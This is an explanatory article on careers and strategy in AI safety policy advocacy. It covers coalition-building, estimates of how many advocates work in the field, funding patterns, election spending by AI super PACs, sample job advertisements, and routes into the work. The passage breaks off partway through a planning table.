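Policy advocates rely on other people for training, funding and information about what other groups are asking legislators to do. AI safety organisations call the work of providing this support field-building. In a 2026 career review in 80,000 Hours' *Narrations*, Aaron Gertler describes field-builders as the people who recruit, train and connect researchers, policymakers and communicators, and calls the work highly neglected. Strategy consultants become field-builders when they move from helping one client at a time to trying to get many organisations to act together.

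### A network modelled on the climate movement

After the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Future Matters proposed an international network for groups concerned with AI safety or AI ethics, modelled on the then 35-year-old Climate Action Network International. According to the proposal on Manifund, the climate network had 1,900 member organisations in 130 countries, along with legally independent national and regional networks. Future Matters wanted the AI network's executive director to be Kyle Gracey, who had written about the climate network's history and structure.

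Members of a network like this still run their own campaigns, but they can use it to agree on positions before an international conference, exchange confidential information and help newer groups. Future Matters planned to spend the first year asking potential members what they needed, signing up founders mainly in the EU, the UK and the US, and starting regular calls. Members would eventually pay dues scaled to their budgets, though Future Matters expected these to cover less than half of the costs. It sought €300,000 for the year, including €244,000 to pay a director and a coordinator. Individual donors had given €155,000.

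Future Matters argued that earlier attempts had involved few organisations, ended within months or after a single event, and usually had a leader with its own policy positions. A group that wants to halt AI development may not trust joint meetings chaired by a group that wants light disclosure rules. A neutral host avoids this problem, but it still decides whom to invite and what to discuss.

AI advocacy is only partly comparable to climate campaigning. AI groups have no treaty negotiations like the UN conference that climate groups prepare for every year. They also disagree about which harms matter most, whereas nearly all climate groups want emissions to fall.

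### The groups that exist in 2026

Future Matters runs several separate groups, most of which it has started or taken over since early 2025. They include the group for leaders of American advocacy organisations, the coalition on AI and biosecurity, which has grown from six organisations to ten, and a global coalition that tries to align AI safety work across countries. According to Founders Pledge, other organisations handed two international groups to Future Matters because they could not keep them going. This is better evidence of demand than the membership figures, although it comes from a funder explaining its own grant.

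If most of its 30 or more members are active, the American group easily passes the threshold of about a dozen that Future Matters had set for the original network. But Future Matters gives only the number of organisations, not how many regularly take part or what they have agreed. Its account also mentions AI governance, AI safety and biosecurity but not AI ethics. The result looks most like the partial success that Future Matters predicted in its premortem, in which several networks emerge but the divisions between them remain.

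The $301,600 grant from Founders Pledge is about $2,300 for each of the roughly 130 organisations in the groups, or about a week's pay for someone who earns $120,000 a year. If the grant lasts a year, it is good value as long as coordination saves each organisation more than a week of work. The money would still be hard to collect from the members, since each would benefit even if only the others paid, so a funder has a good reason to pay instead.

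### Responding together to a new model

A standing group is meant to prevent the duplicated work that followed the release of Claude Mythos. If 50 organisations each spend ten hours reading the developer's safety report and checking its claims, the work takes 500 hours. If three of them do this and the other 47 each spend an hour on their summary, it takes 77 hours. The members can then decide who should respond, and organisations with nothing to add can stay out of it. A biosecurity group might brief health officials about the model's knowledge of viruses, while a group with contacts in the Senate looks for a sponsor for a bill.

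The members also need to compare their requests before they meet officials. If one group tells a senator's aide that voluntary testing is enough and an hour later another asks for compulsory testing, the aide may conclude that people in the field don't know what they want. The groups can keep their positions, but they should at least tell the aide that they disagree and explain why.

Much of this has to happen before the release, because a group that starts drafting after the news breaks may miss the policy window. Future Matters wants its new American strategist to build "joint foresight and rapid-response capability", which could mean agreeing in advance what to ask for if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability.

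### The case against one voice

Shared work can also spread mistakes. If the three organisations that read the safety report overlook a weak test, the other 47 will repeat their error. Leaders who meet regularly may come to share assumptions that nobody outside the group would accept. Future Matters' premortem included a version of this worry, that the first members would set the network's values and discourage later members. A standing group could reduce the risk by having two teams read the report separately, one of them from outside the usual circle.

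Coalition members struggle to agree on a common message when they want different things. PauseAI campaigns to stop the development of the most advanced systems, while many Washington groups ask for testing or disclosure. A statement that suits them all may be too vague for a legislator to act on. Separate campaigns have an advantage because a demand to stop development can make a request for outside audits look moderate. Legislators may also give less weight to 30 letters once they learn that they all came from the same meeting.

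The division between AI safety and AI ethics is harder to bridge. AI ethics groups mostly work on harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, surveillance and unfair treatment at work. Some regard talk of human extinction as a distraction that makes companies' products sound more powerful than they are. Many AI safety advocates reply that present harms, however serious, could not kill everyone. Readers of Transformer had a related argument after an opinion article suggested that unemployed people deserved more of a voice in AI safety advocacy. One objected that job losses are a problem for AI governance in general and have nothing to do with safety.

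The two sides worked together against the federal moratorium on state AI laws, but Future Matters thought a failed attempt at closer cooperation could make relations worse. It is therefore safer for a network to share information and timing between the two sides, and to leave joint messages to smaller coalitions that already agree on what to ask for.

### How many advocates there are

Coordination is of limited use if the field has few advocates. The most widely cited estimate is that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, made this estimate using LinkedIn, according to Michael Dickens's review of the field for Rethink Priorities.

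In 2025, Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates at American organisations, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He sorted staff by the job titles on the organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages. He classed researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and people in government relations, communications and engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisations did. He left out people who work on technical AI safety, government employees and most professors.

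The estimate has several weaknesses. Green-Lowe made quick judgements about who belonged in the field and did not publish his list, so outsiders cannot easily check those judgements. He also had a reason to want a high ratio, because his own group was short of money. He left out its ten staff, saying they would probably soon lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1.

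Job titles are also only a rough guide to who does advocacy, since many researchers brief officials. Green-Lowe tried to allow for this by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals. This brought the ratio down to a little under three. The exact number is uncertain, but advocates would be the majority only if the estimate were very far off.

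Newer figures measure different things. A worldwide list from September 2025 counts about 1,100 full-time staff at AI safety organisations, of whom roughly 500 do non-technical work. The groups it labels as advocacy employ 79 of these. But it classifies Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, as governance and the AI Futures Project, best known for forecasts, as advocacy. In Britain, a team writing on BlueDot Impact's blog interviewed about 30 people who work on AI safety and concluded that too few do public-facing advocacy. The interviews support Green-Lowe's general point but give no number.

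The corporate side is much larger. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures and found 3,570 people who lobbied on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Many worked for several clients, so the researchers also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings, or 82%, and universities, unions and advocacy groups made up the rest.

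Comparing these 5,016 pairings with Green-Lowe's 56 advocates would be misleading. Most of the lobbyists also work on other issues, and one who mentions AI once while discussing hospital payments counts as much as one who spends the whole year fighting a safety bill. However, a company with dozens of lobbyists in Congress is unlikely to miss an amendment that a group with one lobbyist could easily miss.

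### The Center for AI Policy

Green-Lowe's own organisation, the Center for AI Policy, closed in 2025. It had wanted Congress to license the most advanced AI systems and require independent evaluations, which was far more than most groups in Washington asked for. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices. They also organised eight briefings, which more than 150 congressional staff attended, and a demonstration day where researchers showed legislators' staff some of the risks.

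The Center's former staff say that congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more powers, but they admit they are unsure how much difference the Center made. Its licensing bill did not become law, though research by Baumgartner and colleagues suggests that two years is too short to judge an attempt at such a large change.

The immediate cause of the closure was a lack of money. Former staff think that funders held advocacy to an unreasonably high standard and preferred research because its results are easier to see. They also acknowledge that the Center hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about strategy, and two early members of the team left.

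A funder could reasonably have refused to support the Center for these reasons and still wanted more advocacy, so the closure is weak evidence that funders reject advocacy in general. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the larger AI safety funders, had supported the Center and several other advocacy groups. The closure does show how fragile a young organisation is when it depends on a few funders.

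### Should more research come first?

Green-Lowe's argument for hiring advocates begins with the idea that policy research mainly helps by making advocates more effective. A researcher whose work helps 1,000 advocates is therefore very useful, but one who helps ten is not. A simple model makes the argument clearer:

Total effect = A × (1 + k × R)

Suppose an advocate working without any researchers has one unit of effect, and each researcher adds 1% of that to every advocate's effect. The 1% is an invented figure. With 56 advocates and 203 researchers, one more researcher adds 0.56 units and one more advocate adds 3.03. In this model, hiring a researcher is better only when advocates outnumber researchers by more than 100.

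Research can often influence decisions without advocates, contrary to the model's assumption. FAR.AI's test led Google to change Gemini without a campaign, and the EU AI Office needs researchers to design the tests it will use to enforce the law. Research also differs in how close it is to a decision. Green-Lowe listed eleven policy ideas that researchers had published, some of them years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail. Those ideas would benefit far more from someone who could write the bill text than from another paper on general principles.

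Leaders in the field seem to agree that advocacy and policy work need a larger share of resources. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on AI and other threats to humanity's survival, asked invitees which of 14 areas most needed significantly more resources. Each person could choose up to three. Advocacy came first, followed by policy and governance, then advocacy aimed at companies. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth.

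*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of a think tank, uses the survey to argue for more work with policymakers. The writer admits to having a stake in the answer. The survey is also biased. Only 59 people allowed the organisers to publish their answers, and a critic pointed out that the organisers had chosen guests who already shared many of the same ideas. Respondents could also have wanted more advocacy because research already had plenty of money, without thinking advocacy was more valuable overall.

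People who would put research first worry that a badly chosen law may last for decades and that its failure could discredit better proposals. Dickens accepts that campaigners would ideally wait ten or 20 years for research to bring experts into agreement, but he thinks there is too little time because AI that transforms society may arrive first. He also expects that legislators could correct a weak law later. In a brief review of historical cases, he found that weak regulation led to stronger regulation more often than not.

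Much of the disagreement depends on how soon someone expects the danger. There is time to wait for better research if the danger is 20 years away, but someone who expects it in three has to work with what is already known. Even then, they need research on the particular rule they are asking for. SB 53, for example, passed with the help of a report by the governor's experts, which more meetings could not have replaced.

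### What training programmes supply

Dickens also thinks the risk of advocacy backfiring is smaller than many people fear. Funders who are less confident of this will want advocates with good political judgement, but few training programmes aim to produce them. Clay (2025), in *AI Safety’s Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, argues that young people go into research because the available programmes prepare them for it. He cites a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism who considered leadership, policy expertise and media work more neglected than research. If graduates of research programmes go on to run the next programmes, the imbalance will tend to continue.

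The field has many applicants. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, runs a three-month fellowship twice a year for 60 to 70 people. According to its 2026 job advertisement, *Talent Program Manager*, GovAI accepts about 0.5% of applicants, which implies 12,000 to 14,000 applications for each round. GovAI says the field most needs experienced people, such as policy advisers, research managers and heads of communications. They often have the skills but know little about AI governance and have no obvious way into the field.

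GovAI also runs an eight-week, part-time course for people from fields such as law and national security, and may try a visitor programme for senior professionals. Both would probably help advocacy more than another fellowship for recent graduates. A former chief of staff to a senator can learn the basics of AI policy in a few months, far less time than a graduate who understands AI would need to build the same contacts in Congress.

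### Who pays for the field

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, a 2026 post addressed to donors, lists some of the funder's 2025 grants. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, received $36.6 million. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, received $25.6 million, and the research fellowship MATS received nearly $40 million. By comparison, the largest grant identified in the post for an organisation that can lobby without limit was $3 million, to Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024.

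The post also undercounts Coefficient Giving's policy grants when it says that only three of the funder's 158 listed AI grants in 2025 went to policy work. A commenter named five more, each over $1 million, and the post's author admitted having searched for little more than the word "policy". The corrected figures still show far more money going to research and training than to lobbying, but they no longer suggest that the funder ignores policy.

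Tax law explains part of the difference. In the post's example, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million saves about $341,000 in federal tax if the gift goes to a charity, but nothing if it goes to a 501(c)(4), the legal form that can lobby freely. Many foundations and company matching schemes do not support 501(c)(4)s, so these groups rely more on individuals.

A field with one dominant funder is also vulnerable to that funder's decisions. According to the post, the 80,000 Hours founder Benjamin Todd wrote in January 2025 that Coefficient Giving had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation, which later helped to organise the letter on DNA screening. If other funders had not supported these organisations, AI safety could have lost some of its best contacts among Republicans. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety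 and Security Need More Funders* (2025) also argues that the field should depend less on Coefficient Giving and that a wider range of donors would make the field more resilient.

Advocates often justify requests for money by comparing themselves with industry. The post compares more than $100 million of industry lobbying in 2025 with $310,000 by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. But the larger figure covers all federal lobbying by 11 technology companies, including on subjects unrelated to AI safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year. This is a better figure, but it also covers far more than safety, so the imbalance is large but its exact size is unknown.

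### Donor-funded fellows in Congress

Some donors pay for people who work inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy grants helped set up, funds fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023, Politico reported that some of these fellows were working on AI policy for influential offices. Critics told Politico that a billionaire's foundation with ties to leading AI companies was steering Congress to focus on speculative disasters and towards rules that might protect those companies from competition. Horizon replied that it was not trying to promote a policy agenda.

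Scientific societies have funded congressional fellows since the 1970s, because legislators need technical advice but have small staff budgets. The office that hosts a fellow supervises the work and can ignore the advice. But a funder can influence policy without giving instructions, by supporting a programme that selects people who already share its concerns. Offices could address much of the criticism by publishing who pays each fellow and keeping fellows away from decisions that affect their funders. They could also take fellows from several programmes, so that no single donor supplies most of Congress's advice on AI.

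### OpenAI's subpoenas

In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, whose general counsel received a subpoena at home. At the time, OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, who opposed its plan to become a for-profit company.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side or opposed its plan. Encode had filed a brief in the case, so a question about its links to Musk was relevant. But Encode's subpoena also asked about SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's lawsuit. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog, The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him to list the journalists and congressional offices he had spoken to about its plans. Encode and The Midas Project both said Musk did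 not fund them.

Whatever OpenAI intended, such a request burdens a small organisation far more than a large company. The small organisation's director may have to spend weeks with lawyers, and officials may stop talking to her if they fear their messages will end up in court. Advocacy groups can prepare by keeping clear records of who funds them and arranging legal help early. A coordination group could also provide legal help to all its members.

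### Rival political committees

The largest sums in AI politics now go into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025, supports candidates who want a single national framework for AI instead of differing state laws. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates as long as it does not coordinate with their campaigns. Public First supports candidates who want stricter regulation. Both groups have affiliated committees.

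Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Leading the Future raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, part of the rival network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The table's figures for the November 2026 elections come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), which appeared before officials had declared every result.

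| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Both sides claimed success. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help. Leading the Future could point to the 41 winners it had backed and to the defeat of Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In May it had claimed primary victories in four states, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*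 (2026). At the time it was also supporting Jay Obernolte, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, the preemption bill.

The win rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a WIRED report that most of its candidates in competitive races lost. One of them, Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, lost despite more than $4 million from pro-industry committees. But Democrats did well across the country that day, so AI may have had little to do with her defeat. Public First spent almost twice as much as its rival on Bores's primary and still lost.

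Both networks concentrated on primaries. HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an analysis The Intercept published days before the election, which found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports Leading the Future's explanation that money does more in primaries, where it can make a candidate better known and shape their approach to AI. The networks may also have held back, as The Intercept thought, because they saw how voters felt about AI and data centres.

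Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, believes Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators out of supporting any AI safety rules. If so, election results are the wrong way to judge the group's success, because a state senator who watched $8 million go into defeating Bores might decide not to introduce a bill, and nobody outside her office would know. The November results may have weakened this threat. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, quote Bores as calling an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign".

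Advocates should be careful about treating the results as support for their own proposals. In the exit poll that NDTV Profit cites, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But many campaigns were about data centres, and a voter who is angry about an electricity bill may have no opinion on outside audits of AI models.

Public First's reliance on Anthropic also makes it harder for the safety side to present itself as independent. Anthropic supports some rules that would bind it, including SB 53, but it could prefer rules that it already meets and its competitors do not. Groups that benefit from Anthropic's money can address this suspicion by publishing their funding and pressing for measures Anthropic opposes when they think those measures are needed. They will probably face questions about their independence again soon, since Leading the Future plans to spend in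 the 2028 elections and Guardrails Alliance, another group that wants stricter rules, has promised to oppose candidates backed by Leading the Future.

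## Skills, hiring, pay and ways in

Far more people apply to work in AI safety than the field can employ, yet 80,000 Hours has heard that advocacy organisations sometimes struggle to find good candidates. Job advertisements are the best public evidence of what employers want, but they describe an ideal candidate, and the person hired may be quite different.

### Nine posts from 2026

Advocacy groups want people who can get meetings and use them well. ControlAI's *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026) advertises a job in Washington at a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On a typical day, the adviser might email dozens of legislators' staff in the morning, meet congressional offices in the afternoon and improve the briefing materials in the evening. ControlAI's *(UK) Policy Advisor* describes similar work in Westminster. AI Policy Network's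 *Vice President of Government Affairs* (2026) is for a much more senior lobbyist, who will cover half of the Senate's offices and must already know the staff of Senate leaders and committees. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Policy Analyst* combines research with advocacy. The analyst designs policies on AI and the economy, briefs congressional staff and helps the group decide which bills to endorse.

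Think tanks put research first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senior Manager, AI Safety and Security Policy* is for someone who can assess technical claims about AI and write proposals that officials could carry out. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Biosecurity Policy Manager* allots roughly 60% of time to developing policy, 25% mainly to dealing with government, and 15% to work with colleagues, including fundraising. The Future Society's *AI Governance Roles, European Team* (2026) covers three levels of seniority, all of which combine research with advisory and advocacy work.

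The two consulting posts are unusual, and their advertisements give little direct evidence of what someone needs to advise individual clients. Future Matters wants a strategist mainly to bring American AI governance organisations together, but also to find bottlenecks and plan backwards from outcomes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senior Advisor* advertisement is for a part-time consultant on AI and global risks, including biological weapons, but 80% of the work is policy research.

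| Employer and role | Experience asked for | Pay | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Network, vice president of government affairs | At least 8 years in federal government affairs, lobbying or senior Senate jobs | $260,000–340,000 | Washington |
| Future Matters, senior strategist | Mid-career, having built something in a political field | $132,675–163,190 | US, preferably Washington or the Bay Area |
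| Federation of American Scientists, senior manager | At least 6 years, some of it in AI safety policy | $110,000–135,000 | Washington |
| ControlAI, policy adviser | Early-career or experienced, none needed in AI | $90,000–160,000 | Washington |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, policy analyst | Relevant degree, 2–3 years preferred | $80,000–100,000 | Washington |
| Federation of American Scientists, senior adviser (consultant) | At least 8 years | $115–150 an hour | Preferably Washington |
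| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, biosecurity policy manager | Biosecurity or a related field | £70,000–90,000 | UK, two days a week in London |
| ControlAI, policy adviser | None needed in AI, knowledge of Parliament desirable | £60,000–80,000 | London |
| The Future Society, European team | Analyst to senior associate | €4,491–7,625 a month | Brussels or remote in the EU |

Three of these advertisements are undated but were online in 2026, and the Federation's consultant was due to start in December 2025. Nine advertisements are enough to show that a certain kind of job exists, such as one in AI advocacy that needs no experience of AI, but not how common it is or what the average advocate earns. Only one of the nine posts is strictly in biosecurity, so the table is no use for comparing pay between the two fields. The closest equivalent in Brussels, CEPS's *Research Fellow/Senior Research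 Fellow*, covers health, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology. Employers also fill some jobs, especially senior ones, without advertising them.

The advertised ranges can also be misleading. ControlAI expects most new staff in Washington to start in the lower half of its range, at $90,000 to $125,000. The Federation's consultant earns slightly more than twice as much an hour as its senior manager, whose salary comes to about $53 to $65 an hour for a 40-hour week. But the consultant gets at most 25 hours a week for six months, and contractors normally buy their own health insurance and get no paid holidays.

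The highest salary goes to the person with the best contacts in the Senate. This fits Bertrand and colleagues' finding that lobbyists' clients paid more consistently for connections than for expertise. Pay also varies by type of organisation. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute offered €75,000 to €135,000 for someone in Brussels to work on enforcing EU rules for general-purpose AI. That year PauseAI, a grassroots campaign, offered €40,000 to €60,000 for a communications director.

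### Skills and how employers test them

Advocates depend most on their judgement of an audience. According to 80,000 Hours, good advocates can predict how a person will respond to a message. AI Policy Network wants its vice president to be able to present AI safety as a matter of national security, economic resilience or democratic governance, depending on the audience. An interviewer can test this skill by playing a sceptical senator. A candidate can demonstrate it by writing the same brief for two readers, perhaps a Republican on the armed services committee and a Democrat who works on consumer protection, changing the emphasis but keeping the facts and the request the same.

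Only some posts require knowledge of how a legislature works. AI Policy Network needs someone who understands Senate procedure and can spot chances to add AI provisions to the annual defence and spending bills. ControlAI would like its London adviser to understand Parliament but thinks a new hire could learn quickly on the job. To test this knowledge, an interviewer can name a bill now before the legislature and ask who could stop it next. Someone who has never worked in a legislature can prepare by following one bill from introduction to vote, comparing its versions, and writing a page on when it changed and who had the power to change it.

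Several employers test writing before they meet the candidate. Future Matters asks for answers of 150 to 200 words instead of a cover letter, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience sets limits of 150 to 250 words. Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for a writing sample and a cover letter of no more than one page. These limits let employers see whether a candidate can decide what matters. The best sample is probably a brief recommending a specific action to a specific official, since many applicants will send a master's essay.

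Future Matters wants "a proven track record as an outcome-focused convener", meaning someone who brings people together and gets a result. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk* (Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes) describes how academics at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk do this for the Biological Weapons Convention. The academics ask a specialist in the negotiations what they could realistically achieve, talk to the people involved to build trust, and hold a workshop where each participant presents for five minutes. They then write different versions of the report for different readers. A candidate's description of a meeting doesn't show whether it led to anything, so an employer should call somebody who attended and ask what happened afterwards. A candidate who has never convened officials can use a smaller example, such as getting tenants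 and a landlord to agree on a schedule of repairs.

Advocates also have to tolerate failure. ControlAI warns candidates that they will hear "no" dozens of times, and 80,000 Hours says that opponents may try to intimidate them. An interviewer can test this by asking about a campaign the candidate lost and what she did the following week. A lost local election is good evidence if she can explain what she changed for the next one. ControlAI also wants people who don't accept "no" as a final answer, but a persistent advocate should come back with a new reason to talk.

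### The dispute over technical knowledge

ControlAI says it is not looking for technical or AI safety experience, because exceptional people can learn much of what they need quickly. Some advocates told 80,000 Hours that candidates overestimate how much expertise they need. Future Matters lists working knowledge of American politics among its main criteria and knowledge of AI governance as a bonus.

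Other employers want much more technical knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists requires its senior manager to understand the methods and limitations of technical AI research, and prefers someone who has built or deployed AI systems. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is particularly interested in candidates who know both machine learning and biology. For people who want to enter the US government, 80,000 Hours thinks a job that proves they understand the technology is often more valuable than a general policy background. The former staff of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that closed in 2025, also listed a lack of technical expertise among its weaknesses.

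Much of this disagreement comes from differences between the jobs. ControlAI's London adviser delivers messages her colleagues have already agreed on, while a think tank's staff have to make new claims, and a bad definition in their proposal could end up in a law. Even so, ControlAI may be underestimating what its advisers need to know, since a legislator's second question is often harder than the first. An adviser should know enough to answer it honestly or to recognise when she has to ask a colleague. Biosecurity advocates need more training, or a colleague who has it, because they might otherwise publish a dangerous detail without noticing.

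One solution is to divide the work. PDE, a Brussels think tank on AI safety, advertises a policy track and a research track. Policy staff write briefs and maintain relationships in Brussels. Research staff study subjects such as technical standards and incident reporting, and turn their findings into material policymakers can use.

An employer can test subject knowledge by giving the candidate a developer's safety report and asking what it fails to show. Candidates can practise by summarising such a report on one page for a legislator's aide, then asking a researcher to mark the mistakes.

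### From application to offer

Future Matters first asks applicants for a CV and short answers, then holds a conversational interview, sets a paid work task, arranges an interview with the managing director and checks references. Other employers use similar steps in a different order. ControlAI sets a two-hour task in Washington, and The Future Society's hiring process for its *Senior Associate, AI Governance* role includes three hours of paid work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience combines its work test and interview in one 90-minute session, so the interviewer can ask how the candidate reached an answer.

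Americans for Responsible Innovation relies on its writing sample and four interviews, which last two and a half hours in total, to assess candidates. The future supervisor asks about substance, a panel looks for "cultural fit", and the department head considers the candidate's potential. Cultural fit is the weakest of these tests, because interviewers can easily mistake someone who resembles them for someone who would do the job well.

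A successful candidate at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience spends 3.5 to 6.5 hours on the process, including one to four hours on the application form. Applicants may want to ask early whether an employer pays for longer tasks and, if they need a visa, whether it can sponsor one. The Federation and ControlAI's Washington office cannot sponsor visas, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience may be able to, and ControlAI in London will help exceptional candidates.

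All three employers encourage people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement. Contacts still help, and Americans for Responsible Innovation pays outsiders $1,500 or $3,000, depending on the role, for recommending someone it hires.

### Routes into the work

*The US AI policy landscape*, a career guide posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises newcomers against looking only for jobs in AI. A congressional intern may spend much of the day answering phones, but will learn how policymakers talk and meet people who can help later. The guide makes a partial exception for people who expect the most important decisions on AI within three to five years. It says they should specialise sooner and might consider congressional staff jobs. These often require only a bachelor's degree and can lead to quick promotion.

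**Legislative staff.** 80,000 Hours considers work for a legislature or the executive branch the most valuable preparation for advocacy. Former aides have contacts, know the procedures and have a sense of what a busy office will read. They usually have to learn the technical subject, and they must get used to asking for things they once had some power to grant. State government jobs are less competitive than federal ones, and states pass laws faster, so a newcomer may get to work on a bill from start to finish sooner.

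**Campaigns.** Election campaigns teach people to organise volunteers, work to a deadline and keep to a message. A campaign worker may also get a job in the legislature if her candidate wins. Campaigns on other issues, such as animal welfare or data privacy, teach similar skills and don't necessarily tie her to a party. Campaigners moving into policy have to learn legislative detail and become comfortable negotiating in private.

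**Communications.** One expert told 80,000 Hours that AI advocacy urgently needs people who can get media coverage and attention online. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Policy Communications Manager* role is for someone who can turn complex ideas into stories and grassroots support. Journalists and publicists already know how to do this, but they need to learn the subject well enough not to exaggerate, and to care more about reaching the right ten officials than reaching 100,000 readers.

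**Law.** Lawyers can draft bills, check compliance and go to court. In 2026, the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* listed a remote US job for a lawyer to work on lawsuits, comments on regulations and freedom of information requests about AI and biotechnology. A lawyer who moves into legislative work has to learn political bargaining, because a bill may need less clear wording to win another senator's vote.

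**Management consulting.** Future Matters' job advertisement first asks for a record of building something in politics. It lists experience with structured methods and with training other people, which management consultants often have, as a bonus. A business consultant could get some of the political experience by helping a local campaign or working for an institute that advises governments, such as the Tony Blair Institute in London, which has advertised for a *Policy Advisor* on AI governance.

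Rios Rojas and colleagues tell scientists that they can start policy work without understanding every stage of policymaking, because officials mainly want their expertise. Scientists do have to learn to write briefly and speak to people with other priorities. All six cases of policy work in their report required interpersonal skills, but only three listed expertise in the topic or a technical method. The report draws mostly on the experience of one academic centre, so it may understate how hard policy work is for scientists at less well-known institutions.

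**Fellowships.** A fellowship gives people from any of these backgrounds training, contacts and a credential. Talos Network offers an AI policy course and a week in Brussels. Many of its fellows then do a paid four- to six-month placement at an organisation such as The Future Society or the Centre for Future Generations. Fellows still have to learn how a particular office works. Fellowships as competitive as GovAI's are too uncertain to be anyone's only plan.

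### Moving between government and advocacy

80,000 Hours says it is typically easier to move from government into advocacy than the other way round. One reason is that advocacy groups often want people who have worked in government, as AI Policy Network's job advertisement shows. Government employers have less need for people with experience in seeking meetings with officials.

Government jobs also have more barriers. Most federal posts require American citizenship, and some need a security clearance that takes many months. Almost all jobs in Congress are partisan, and a donation to one party can rule a person out of many jobs with the other. Offices also look at candidates' social media, where they may find an advocate's past criticism of their party's AI policy. Aides who leave for advocacy face fewer obstacles, though some senior staff have to wait before they can lobby their old colleagues.

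Someone equally attracted to both should therefore usually try government first. Advocates can still get into government, particularly through a fellowship, an election campaign or a junior job at a think tank.

### Drawbacks

The field has few jobs, even though it needs more advocates. The programme described in School for Moral Ambition's *Policy Expert AI in Europe* will have a team of three after it makes two hires. Someone who leaves one of these jobs may have to move to another city or work on another subject for a while. 80,000 Hours suggests that people without relevant experience consider spending a year in a job such as legislative staffing or public relations, and they could also return to that work later.

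Many jobs depend on short grants. The Federation's senior manager post lasts one year, and the Federation will extend it only if it still has the money and needs the role. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Biosecurity Fellowship Manager* post pays £70,000 to £75,000 and also lasts 12 months. People on such contracts may have to start looking for another job after eight months, just as officials are getting to know them.

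Party politics affects advocates even if their employer is nonpartisan. In May 2026, ControlAI wanted its Washington adviser to concentrate on Republicans. An advocate's contacts in one party can become much less useful after an election.

Advocacy is slow and may never succeed. Baumgartner and colleagues found that lobbying often goes on for years, so a person on a one-year contract will probably leave before she knows whether her work succeeded. 80,000 Hours advises people not to enter advocacy unless they can accept that they might never achieve their goals. Government staff work long hours, with little job security and frequent changes of boss.

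### A three-month test

A person can learn a lot about her fit for this work before leaving her job. The plan below takes about five hours a week, for a total of 60 hours. She needs a bill that interests her and that a legislature is currently considering. State bills often move faster than federal ones. In biosecurity, she should choose a bill on funding or oversight and use only material that reputable organisations have already published.

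| Weeks | Task | Sign of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Read every version of the bill and write a two-page brief for one legislator | A friend can repeat the request after reading for five minutes |
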